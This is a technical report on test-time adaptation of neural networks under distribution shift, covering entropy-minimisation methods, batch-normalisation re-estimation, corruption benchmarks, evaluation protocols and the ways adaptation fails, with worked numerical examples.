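# Test-time adaptation of neural networks under distribution shift: how it fails and what predicts failure

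## What test-time adaptation is and how it can fail

Test-time adaptation (TTA) uses unlabelled inputs to change a trained neural network, or its outputs, while the network is in use. It aims to limit the accuracy lost when incoming data differ from the training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Research on TTA for deep networks grew quickly from around 2020, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers. Adaptation often raises accuracy, but it can also lower it, leave it unchanged, or make the network give every input the same label. No general theory rules out these failures. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), existing results hold only for particular objectives, update rules and kinds of data stream.

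### A classifier in fog

Take an image classifier that engineers trained on clear photographs of cars, buses and lorries. The trained network before any adaptation is the source model. It has two parts. A long stack of layers turns each image into a list of numbers, the image's features. A final layer, the classifier head, turns the features into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z(c) into probabilities that sum to one:

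p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Suppose a clear photograph of a car produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for car, bus and lorry. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. In fog the same car might produce 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The prediction is still "car", but a less confident one. Shannon entropy puts a number on the confidence:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

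Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the prediction for the clear photograph has an entropy of 0.27 and the prediction for the foggy one has 0.83, where the maximum is 1.10.

When a camera delivers a batch of 64 foggy images, the network predicts a label for each and outputs the labels. The adaptation method then computes the average entropy of the 64 predictions and changes some of the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The updated network processes the next 64 images, and the cycle repeats. Tent, an influential early method (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), works roughly this way. Because the update comes after the labels are output, adapting to one batch can only help with later batches.

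The calculation uses no labels. A foggy bus that the network mistakes for a car, with the same logits of 2, 1 and 0, has the same entropy as the foggy car, so an update that lowers its entropy makes the mistake more confident. The method therefore assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. Wang and colleagues had evidence for this assumption, since predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on artificially corrupted images. But that pattern is an average, and the assumption can fail on a particular kind of shift.

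### Two kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution p(x) of inputs x changes between training and use, while p(y | x), the probability of a label y given the input, stays the same. Fog is an example, since it changes the images without changing what they depict. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, while p(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. This would happen if the camera moved from a suburban street to a bus depot in clear weather. Niu and colleagues give medical screening and fraud detection as practical cases of label shift, since the prevalence of a disease or a fraud varies over time. Most TTA research addresses covariate shift, though real shifts often combine the two.

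The combination is difficult to handle because an adaptation method has access only to the inputs x. Suppose the network labels 50 of the 64 foggy images "bus". The camera may be at a bus depot, in which case the predictions are fine. Or the fog may have moved the features of cars and lorries towards the region that the head assigns to buses. The network then has a prediction bias, which is a gap between how often it predicts a class and how often the class occurs. The predicted label counts are the same in both cases, so a method that pushes them towards equality reduces the bias in the second case but makes correct predictions wrong in the first.

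### How TTA differs from its neighbours

Several other approaches also deal with shifted data or with computation at the time of use.

| Approach | Data from the new conditions | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Never after training |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled, alongside the labelled training data | Before use |
| Source-free domain adaptation | A whole unlabelled test set, gathered in advance | Before the final predictions, over several passes |
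| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive | During use |
| Test-time scaling | Only the current input | Usually never; the model does more computation per input |

Domain generalisation is meant to prepare a model for fog before deployment, for instance by training on many varied sources, and the deployed model then stays fixed. Source-free domain adaptation uses the foggy images, but offline. Liang, He and Tan (2023) count it as a form of TTA in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, but most later work, like this report, uses the term only for adaptation that runs alongside prediction.

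A method's error can depend on whether it adapts online or offline. Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, where its error without adaptation was 18.2%. Tent cut this to 12.5% when it adapted online in a single pass. When Tent went through the whole test set before predicting, the error was 10.0% after one pass, 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after a hundred. The algorithm was the same throughout, so if one method is tested online and another offline, the difference in their errors may come more from the setting than from the methods.

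In test-time scaling, a language model uses extra computation to reason for longer, or to sample many answers and take a vote, while its parameters stay frozen. Niu and colleagues distinguish adaptation from scaling by whether feedback from test data changes a state that the system then reuses, so the temporary values that any network computes while producing an answer do not count as adaptation. Some systems combine the two, for example by using the result of a vote as a training signal.

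### Preparing for adaptation, and keeping its results

Tent belongs to what its designers named fully test-time adaptation, which needs only an existing model's parameters and unlabelled inputs. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced test-time training, which also requires the network to learn a second task alongside the main one during training. In that paper, the second task is to recognise how many quarter-turns an image has been rotated. The two tasks share most of their layers. When a foggy photograph arrives, the method rotates it, updates the shared layers to recognise the rotation better, and then predicts the class. Because the update comes before the prediction, even the first image can benefit.

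Test-time training requires control over the original training, which a user of someone else's model does not have, and a second task chosen so that improving on it also improves the main task. Fully test-time adaptation needs neither, but it relies more on the model's own predictions and is therefore more vulnerable to errors that reinforce themselves.

Methods also differ in how long an update lasts. Episodic adaptation restores the source model at set points. The standard version of test-time training, for example, takes ten gradient steps on altered copies of one image, makes a prediction, and then discards the changes. Continual adaptation keeps its updates. Sun and colleagues also tested an online version of test-time training that takes one step per image and carries the result forward. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, its accuracy was still rising near the end of 50,000 images.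 Between these extremes, many experiments reset the model whenever a new type of corruption begins, which requires knowing when the corruption changes. Frequent resets limit the effect of a bad update to a few inputs, but they also discard the gains from good updates.

These choices also arise outside image recognition. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) applied TTA to detectors of AI-written text, which have to handle new language models and deliberate disguise. Their method uses the similarity between texts from one model with one disguise, which is visible in a batch but not in a single text. The commercial detector Pangram caught 27.0% of their disguised texts, and the adaptive detector caught 93.3%. The researchers had tuned that disguise against Pangram, so the comparison favours the adaptive detector. Still, when they then tuned disguises against earlier versions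 of the adaptive detector, the version with access to the new unlabelled texts caught 99% in the last round.

The researchers' main method retrains a small language model on labelled human writing together with the unlabelled batch, so it is not fully test-time adaptation. The retraining takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions* (Zewe, 2026) describes a detector that adapts without retraining from scratch, but that description fits only a streaming variant, based on test-time training, that the researchers tested separately.

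### Four kinds of failure

Adaptation is harmful when it leaves accuracy below that of the source model on the same data. This happened in the earliest work. When Wang and colleagues reversed their digit experiment, training on handwritten digits and testing on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from the source model's 71.3% to 79.8%. Harm can also appear late in adaptation. Niu and colleagues cite research in which prolonged entropy minimisation first improved accuracy and then undid the improvement, so average accuracy over the whole stream can hide low accuracy at the end.

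Adaptation can also be inactive, meaning that it uses computation but does no better than a simpler baseline. One such baseline is the source model. Another uses the test batch to recompute the means and variances that the network's batch normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs, with no gradient step. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, this recomputation alone gave an error of 49.9% and Tent gave 44.0%, so entropy minimisation accounts for at most 5.9 points of the improvement there. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the original collection procedure for well-known image datasets, the source models also lose accuracy, but Tent recovered none of it.

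How well adaptation works seems to depend largely on the type of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a controlled study of a model that matches images with text, found that methods which adapt normalisation layers performed well on corrupted images but were much less competitive on natural shifts and fine-grained categories. One plausible reason is that these layers correct local image statistics, so they have little to correct when the change is more abstract, such as a move to unfamiliar categories.

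In collapse, the adapted model assigns nearly all inputs to one class or a few. If K classes are equally common, a model that always predicts the same class has an accuracy of 1/K, which is 0.1% for a thousand classes. A collapsed model can have an average entropy close to zero, and so score almost perfectly on the objective that the method optimises. A model can also get worse while still using all its classes. Collapse usually harms accuracy, except when nearly all inputs belong to the predicted class. For example, a model that labels every image "bus" is accurate at a bus depot, but its accuracy falls if the camera is moved to a place with fewer buses.

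Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on the kind of data the model was originally trained on. If a model trained on clear images adapts to foggy ones, it has to be tested on clear images again to detect forgetting. Whether forgetting is a failure depends on how the model is used. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, online test-time training beat a domain adaptation method on 13 of 15 types of corruption, although the domain adaptation method had the entire unlabelled test set from the start. They suggested that the domain adaptation method had to find features that suit both the original and the new data, while their own model did not have to keep working on the original data, but they did not test this directly. When conditions keep changing, forgetting is a problem, and Niu and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of continual adaptation, together with the accumulation of errors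 from one update to the next.

### Predictors, symptoms and causes

A predictor of failure is a quantity measured before the damage, ideally on the source model before the first update, so that there is still time to decide against adapting. A symptom, such as a rising share of images that the model labels "bus", is measured while adaptation is already going wrong. A cause is a factor that changes the outcome when it varies and everything else stays fixed.

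Correlation alone cannot establish a cause. For example, thick fog may distort a network's features and separately make adaptation fail. Distorted features would then reliably predict failure across many foggy datasets, but repairing them might not help. A symptom can also move in the expected direction and carry little information. Falling entropy, for instance, is weak evidence that a model is improving. Over 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, Wang and colleagues found that the change in entropy during adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in loss, which measures actual error.

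Prediction bias can be a predictor, a symptom and a cause of collapse. Measured on the source model in fog, it may serve as a predictor. If it grows as updates accumulate, it is a symptom. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that it is also a cause, because shifted data skew the predicted classes and entropy minimisation then tightens the faulty groupings until all predictions are the same. They report that giving each predicted class an equal contribution to the entropy objective prevented collapse in tests on four medical-imaging datasets and corrupted ImageNet photographs. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it is not quite decisive, since reweighting the objective also changes which images drive the updates and how strongly. A cleaner test would vary the initial bias and leave the objective unchanged.

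Some predictors are also useful only to researchers. For example, the source model's accuracy on foggy images may predict whether adaptation will help, but computing it requires labels, which the operator of a deployed camera does not have.

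## Benchmarks and test streams

Most evidence on when TTA helps comes from a few image datasets. The dataset determines the kind of shift, and the stream, which is how the images reach the model, can change a result as much as the choice of method.

### Artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used software to apply 15 types of corruption to each image:

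| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which gives 75 conditions. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each foggy image, for example, has its own fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

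Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to compare fixed networks, and they asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images. TTA methods do update on these images, though without labels. The original summary measure also differs from the one in most TTA papers. For each corruption type c, it adds up a network's error rates E over the severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

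CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean of the 15 results is the mean corruption error. A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so its error rate averages roughly three quarters of AlexNet's. TTA papers usually report plain accuracy or error instead, often only at severity 5.

Results at severity 5 can overstate how much a method helps under milder corruption. On snowy images from CIFAR-10-C, *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022) reports that Tent reduced the error from 21.93% to 13.93% at severity 5, but only from 9.46% to 8.76% at severity 1. Error also does not always rise with severity, as the unadapted model had a higher error at severity 2 (18.34%) than at severity 3 (16.89%).

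### Natural shifts

Other datasets contain naturally occurring shifts instead of ones generated by formula. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. WILDS collects datasets from practical settings, such as tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Domain-generalisation sets contain the same classes in several styles, so researchers can train a model on some styles and test it on another. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Yearbook, a set of dated portraits, shifts over time, and *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) presents it to the model one year at a time.

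These shifts often include more than the covariate and label shift described earlier. Xiao and Snoek also distinguish conditional shift, in which the appearance of the classes changes but their frequencies do not, and concept shift, in which the same inputs get different labels, perhaps because new annotators follow different rules. Methods that use only unlabelled inputs cannot adapt to pure concept shift, because the distribution of those inputs has not changed.

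Gains on natural shifts tend to be smaller, as Tent's failure to help on ImageNetV2 suggested. On Office-Home, a domain-generalisation set of everyday objects, *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) found that the best result beat the unadapted baseline by only 2–3 points, even with settings chosen using the test labels. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) claim that most TTA methods can handle only corruptions. They are not neutral, since the claim motivates their method, which requires some labels, but the Office-Home result is consistent with it. A ranking of methods on ImageNet-C may therefore not hold on sketches or hospital images.

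### What a stream consists of

To turn a dataset into a stream, an experimenter has to choose the order of the images, the batch size and when to reset the model. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varies the order of domains (here, types of shift) separately from the order of classes. Each can be balanced or imbalanced, and can arrive independently at random, in correlated runs or in a continual sequence. This gives six options for domains and six for classes, or 36 combinations. A table of transition probabilities generates each stream by specifying how likely each domain and class is to follow the current one. For example, a high probability of staying in the same class produces long runs of images from that class.

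Correlated runs are a problem for methods that compute statistics from a batch. If all 64 images in a foggy batch show buses, their average features reflect the buses as well as the fog. A mixture of corruptions causes a different problem, because a correction computed from noisy and foggy images together may suit neither.

A single image provides even less information about the shift. But the effect of batch size depends on the network. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C with a network that uses layer normalisation, which rescales each image by its own statistics. Results varied a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but much less between 16 and 128. Larger batches did not solve the hardest corruptions, such as Gaussian noise.

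Papers use the word "episodic" for different reset schedules. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, the model resets after every batch. In other papers, it often resets only when the corruption changes, which can be after as many as 50,000 images.

A continual test on ImageNet-C usually runs through the 15 corruptions once, switching abruptly from one to the next. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) introduced Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark that changes the corruptions gradually over a much longer stream of ImageNet images. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for TTA on small devices, describes CCC as a test of stability over extended periods. The longer stream can expose a collapse that would begin only after a shorter test had ended.

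### Four protocols on the same images

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The model, a ResNet-50, received one image at a time and made one update per image. It used group normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, does not depend on the other images in a batch. The episodic protocol restored the source model at the start of each corruption, and the continual protocol had no scheduled resets. Both protocols were run on a shuffled stream and on a class-blocked stream, in which all images of a class arrive together.

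The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over the 15 corruptions and ten random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the order of the images.

| Method | Episodic, shuffled | Episodic, class-blocked | Continual, shuffled | Continual, class-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.11 | 24.87 | 1.34 | 1.69 |
| EATA | 38.22 | 30.78 | 27.28 | 7.55 |
| SAR | 35.89 | 35.89 | 12.68 | 21.57 |
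| DeYO | 42.89 | 43.20 | 12.52 | 12.35 |
| ReCAP | 46.86 | 46.26 | 13.94 | 10.92 |
| SaTeen | 45.22 | 44.90 | 10.79 | 11.77 |
| OriTTA | 49.59 | 48.98 | 40.81 | 41.98 |

OriTTA is the researchers' own method. The five between it and Tent are later methods, many of which change which images are used for updates or the size of each update. OriTTA has the highest mean in every column, but the order of the others depends on the protocol. ReCAP is second in both episodic columns. In the continual columns, EATA is second on the shuffled stream and SAR is second on the class-blocked one.

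Tent's episodic average accuracy of 24.11% describes its performance poorly because accuracy varied widely between corruptions. It was 69.80% on brightness and 1.48% on fog. Tent averaged 53.7% on brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, and 13.3% on the other eleven corruptions. No single corruption was within three percentage points of the overall mean. The accuracy tables have no row for the unadapted model, so they don't show whether even 69.80% is an improvement, or on how many corruptions Tent lowers accuracy.

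The continual averages mix early gains with later collapse. SAR reached 44.45% on impulse noise, the third corruption, compared with 29.40% when it started from the source model. Adapting to two other kinds of noise first seems to have helped. But by the last corruption, JPEG compression, its accuracy was 1.94%, compared with 56.24% in the episodic protocol. Tent collapsed sooner, and its accuracy on brightness, the eleventh corruption, was 1.48%, compared with 69.80% in the episodic protocol. This drop reflects damage from the earlier corruptions more than any difficulty with brightness. Every continual run used the same order of corruptions, so the results do not show how much they depend on starting with noise.

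Sorting by class barely affected Tent here, but EATA lost 7 points in the episodic protocol and almost 20 in the continual one. The length of the blocks may matter. Each class fills 50 consecutive images on ImageNet-C, 100 on CIFAR-100-C and 1,000 on CIFAR-10-C. Removing the part of OriTTA that protects classes absent from the stream lowered episodic accuracy on class-blocked streams by 0.8, 1.4 and 8.0 points respectively. The datasets and networks also differ, so block length may not be the whole explanation. Sorting can also raise accuracy, as it did for ReCAP on CIFAR-10-C, where episodic accuracy rose from 48.70% to 58.80%.

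Results also depend on the network. With a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation, Tent averaged 50.95% in the shuffled episodic protocol and 47.85% in the shuffled continual one. A researcher who tested only one network would conclude that Tent is fairly stable if it was the transformer, or that it collapses if it was the ResNet.

### Tuning without labels

Every method that updates by gradient steps needs a learning rate, which sets the step size. If the rate is too low, adaptation does almost nothing, and if it is too high, the model may collapse. The stopping point matters for a similar reason, since each further image can bring another update. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for all the models and methods it examined. A developer with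 labelled test images could try several values and keep the best, but a deployed model receives no labels.

The adaptation objective is a poor substitute for labels. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) gives an example in which two of three learning rates made the model collapse. The online accuracy revealed the collapse, but computing it requires labels. The paper also tuned methods on each of 12 scenarios and tried the resulting settings on all 12. Settings that suited one scenario could ruin the model in another, so choosing well requires knowing in advance what kind of stream will arrive.

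Researchers often build this knowledge into their experiments without pointing it out. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* acknowledges that a validation set from the test distribution may not be available, but it uses separate grid searches for streams with balanced and imbalanced classes. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, the older methods use their published settings, which for the vision transformer include a learning rate half as large in the continual protocol as in the episodic one. An operator who does not know how long a shift will last cannot tell which rate to use.

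Zhao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They tested ten methods on a range of distribution shifts, and BoTTA summarises the weaknesses they found as sensitivity to settings, dependence on the model and limited robustness. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024) identifies the choice of settings as the worst remaining pitfall and proposes using a few human labels to choose between candidate models.

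Researchers have also looked for measures that can select settings without labels. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, these measures worked well on CIFAR-10-C, but on Office-Home they did not detect when adaptation was destructive and so failed to select the safe, unadapted model. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared several such measures and found that none consistently matched selection with test labels. The ranking of the adaptation methods also changed with the measure used. Tuning every method with test labels can bias a comparison too, by favouring methods with more settings to tune.

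Another option is to tune on labelled data from a different shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich made an extra corruption type for each of their four groups of corruptions, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* proposes choosing all settings on these extra types and then testing on other datasets. This avoids tuning on test labels, but it works only if settings chosen on artificial corruptions also work on the shift of interest.

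The 2026 evaluations partly revise this account. Hwang and colleagues used nearly the same constants for OriTTA in all 16 combinations of network, protocol and class order, changing only the learning rate to suit the type of normalisation. OriTTA had the highest mean accuracy in every combination, so tuning for each stream does not seem to be necessary on corruption benchmarks. They had chosen the constants on the ResNet-50 setting shown in the table, so the results there probably overstate how well OriTTA performs. The other networks are a better test, and on those OriTTA led by 8 to 30 points on the two CIFAR benchmarks but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points with the vision transformer. Hwang and colleagues did not test natural shifts. For models that match images with text, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* still lists choosing the best kind of adaptation during use as an open problem.

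### Measuring harm and instability

A fair test needs the source model's accuracy on every condition, where a condition might be one corruption at one severity or one hospital. The gain on a condition is the adapted model's accuracy minus the source model's. The share of conditions with a negative gain shows how often adaptation does harm, and the lowest gain shows how bad the harm can be. Suppose a method gains 10 points on 14 corruptions and loses 60 on the fifteenth. Its average gain is still 5.3 points, but an operator whose images have the fifteenth corruption would be much better off without adaptation. The 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C can also be used to relate harm to properties of the source model, as a study discussed later does.

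The gains can also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues repeated the shuffled episodic test on fog with 100 seeds and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy was below 5%. Tent collapsed in all 100 runs, DeYO in 66, SaTeen in 62 and ReCAP in 33. DeYO's mean accuracy was 21.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points. Its 34 runs that did not collapse must have averaged between 52% and 62%, so the overall mean is far from the average of either group. Even with larger batches of 64, several methods still had standard deviations above 20 points on fog.

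The number of runs limits which failures a test can detect. If a method collapses in a third of runs, ten independent runs will miss the problem less than 2% of the time. If it collapses in one run out of twenty, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and a hundred runs less than 1% of the time. *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates nine methods on ImageNet-C under time limits, reports results from a single seed, so it cannot show how stable its rankings are across seeds.

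The spread of results across seeds also depends on what a seed changes. In an earlier version of Hwang and colleagues' code, the class-blocked stream had the same order for every seed, so the spread could not have reflected class order. In the corrected version, each seed changes both the stream and any random choices within the method. To separate their effects, a test would have to vary the image order while holding the method's randomness fixed. A continual test would also need to vary the order of the corruptions.

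## Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest form of TTA is the baseline without gradient steps described earlier, which only recomputes the batch normalisation statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) and *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) independently proposed it as a correction for corrupted test data. The idea came from domain adaptation, where AdaBN had already recomputed these statistics over an entire new dataset. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) applied AdaBN to corrupted images at about the same time. Tent and many later methods include this step and inherit its weaknesses.

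### How a corruption shifts a channel

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, its activations, which record how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Batch normalisation transforms each activation x in a channel as follows:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ² are computed over all images and grid positions in the current batch. The network also keeps a running average of each. After training, it normally uses the final averages, called the source statistics, for every input.

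Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 on clear images, and fog halves every activation and then adds 2. The mean becomes 3 and the variance 0.25. An activation of 1, which is one standard deviation below the mean on clear images, becomes 2.5 in fog. The source statistics turn this into (2.5 − 2)/1 = 0.5, so a below-average activation is normalised to an above-average value. Many networks then replace negative values with zero. If γ is 1 and β is 0, the next layer receives 0 for the clear image and 0.5 for the foggy one. Statistics computed from foggy images give (2.5 − 3)/0.5 = −1, the same value as for the clear image.

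The correction is exact here because the fog shifts and rescales the whole channel. Noise is harder to undo. If it adds an independent random value with a variance of 1 to activations that also have a variance of 1, new statistics restore the channel's overall mean and variance, but half of that variance is noise. Separate statistics for each channel also cannot restore the correlations between channels. Nado and colleagues found that the correction brought these correlations closer to those of the training data but did not make them match.

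The correction has to be applied throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues used test statistics only in the last normalisation layer, the network performed worse than it did with source statistics everywhere, because uncorrected shifts in earlier layers had already distorted the activations reaching that layer.

### Gains and their limits

On ImageNet-C, re-estimating the statistics lowered the mean corruption error of Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy over all corruptions and severities from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard architectures they tested improved, often by around 10 points of mean corruption error. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% for the source model, 17.3% with re-estimated statistics and 14.3% with Tent. Re-estimation therefore accounted for about nine tenths of Tent's improvement,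 and entropy minimisation for the rest.

The benefit comes from using statistics that fit the corruption, and depends little on whether they come from the images being classified. Nado and colleagues computed statistics from the first batch of each corrupted test set and reused them for all later batches, and the results were only slightly worse than with statistics computed from each batch.

Where there is no consistent shift to correct, the source statistics are already about right, and replacing them can lower accuracy. Nado and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 62.0% to 58.3%. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, so its shift differs from image to image. Schneider and colleagues reduced the error there only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-R, where the shift is more systematic, the error fell from 63.8% to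 59.9%.

Extensive pre-training can also remove the benefit. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics of their largest network, which was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, raised its mean corruption error from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation harmed a network trained with 300 million additional images. They suggest that such a large dataset already contains images similar to the corrupted ones. If so, the source statistics would be more informative than those from a small test batch.

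### Small batches

A batch gives an estimate of the shifted data's mean and variance. If a channel has n independent values with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n. In the fog example σ is 0.5, so four values give a standard error of 0.25, which is a quarter of the distance between the clear and foggy means. With 64 values, the standard error is about 0.06.

The variance estimate is even less reliable. With n values, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so with four values it is 25% too low on average. It also varies from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 61% of the true variance. With 64 values, the estimate is 1.6% too low on average and its standard deviation is 18% of the true variance.

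Convolutional layers provide many values per image, but values at neighbouring positions tend to be similar, so they carry less information than independent values would. With a single image, subtracting the image's own mean also removes any record of how active each channel was overall, which may have been useful for recognising the class.

Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 using only test statistics needed about 8 images per batch to match the source model. Most of the gain was there by 16 to 32 images. For smaller batches, they combined the source statistics, μₛ and σₛ², with the batch statistics, μ_b and σ_b²:

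μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μ_b

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σ_b²

n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the weight given to the source statistics, expressed as a number of images. The user chooses N independently of the size of the training set. With N = 0 the network uses only the batch statistics, and as N grows it approaches the source model.

With N = 16 and n = 4, the source statistics get 16/20, or 80%, of the weight. If the four foggy images have exactly the right mean and variance, the combined mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and the combined variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The foggy activation of 2.5 then becomes 0.33, which is a little better than 0.5 but still far from the correct value of −1. Even so, these settings lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 67.5%, which is almost two thirds of the improvement from using the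 full set of test images. This may be because small corrections add up over the network's many layers.

The table gives Schneider and colleagues' mean corruption error, in per cent, for several combinations of n and N.

| Images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

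With one image and N = 1, the very noisy statistics from that image get half the weight, and the network makes more errors than AlexNet. With 512 images, the choice of N hardly matters.

In theory, the best N depends on the size of the shift. If μₜ and σₜ² are the true mean and variance of the shifted data, the expected squared error of the combined mean is

E[(μ̄ − μₜ)²] = N²(μₛ − μₜ)²/(N + n)² + nσₜ²/(N + n)²

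The first term is the bias from keeping the source statistics, and the second is the noise from having few test images. Both terms appear in Schneider and colleagues' bounds on the distance between the combined and true statistics. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a minimum at N = σₜ²/(μₛ − μₜ)². In the fog example this is 0.25, so the source statistics get little weight. If the mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best value is N = 16.

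This calculation, which covers only the mean of one channel, shows why no fixed N can suit both mild and severe corruption. It does not explain why the best N in the table rises with the batch size. Schneider and colleagues chose N using labelled images corrupted with Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruption types.

An alternative is to keep a running average of the statistics over many test batches. Schneider and colleagues report that this works nearly as well as adapting on the full dataset, even when images arrive one at a time. Small batches are therefore a problem mainly when the network does not retain statistics from earlier ones, or when the test distribution changes faster than the average can adjust.

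### Mixed shifts

Large batches do not help if their images come from different kinds of shift, because a larger batch only estimates the same unsuitable statistics more precisely. Suppose half of a batch is foggy, with a channel mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25, and the other half has a corruption that gives a mean of 1 and the same variance. The shared mean is 2. The shared variance is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from variation within each half and 1 from the difference between their means. After normalisation, the foggy images centre on 0.89 and the others on −0.89, when both should centre on 0.

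In this example the shared statistics are also close to the source values of 2 and 1, so adaptation changes little. Similarly, when Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C into one stream, re-estimating the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

Nado and colleagues found a more favourable result, with test statistics still outperforming source statistics on batches of 500 images containing up to 19 types of corruption. However, they mainly measured calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), which can improve while the error barely changes. Shared statistics can also help when most of the corruptions move a channel in the same direction. Mixing corruptions therefore removes the reason to expect a benefit, although there may still be one.

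### Unequal classes in a batch

A channel's mean also depends on what the images show. If class c makes up a share π(c) of a batch and has a mean activation μ(c), the batch mean is

μ_b = Σ π(c) μ(c)

This changes whenever the class frequencies change, even if each class looks exactly as it did in training.

Take the same channel in clear weather, with only buses and cars. Its mean activation is 2.8 for buses and 1.2 for cars, with a variance of 0.36 within each class. In a balanced batch, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, where the 0.64 comes from the difference between the class means. Both match the source statistics. The table shows what happens as the share of buses grows.

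| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Average bus after normalisation | Average car after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half buses, half cars | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 90% buses, 10% cars | 2.64 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −1.87 |
| Only buses | 2.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | None in batch |

Suppose a classifier head uses only this channel and labels an image "bus" when the normalised value is above 0. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, the head mislabels 9% of buses in the balanced batch, 39% in the batch with 90% buses, and 50% in the batch with only buses. The weather is clear and the head is the same in all three cases. The error rate rises because the method subtracts the difference between buses and cars as if it were a shift.

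Real networks combine many channels, so the damage may be smaller, but the mechanism is the same in each channel that distinguishes between classes. A larger batch helps only if its classes are better balanced. Whenever predictions depend on the whole batch, one input can affect another's predicted label.
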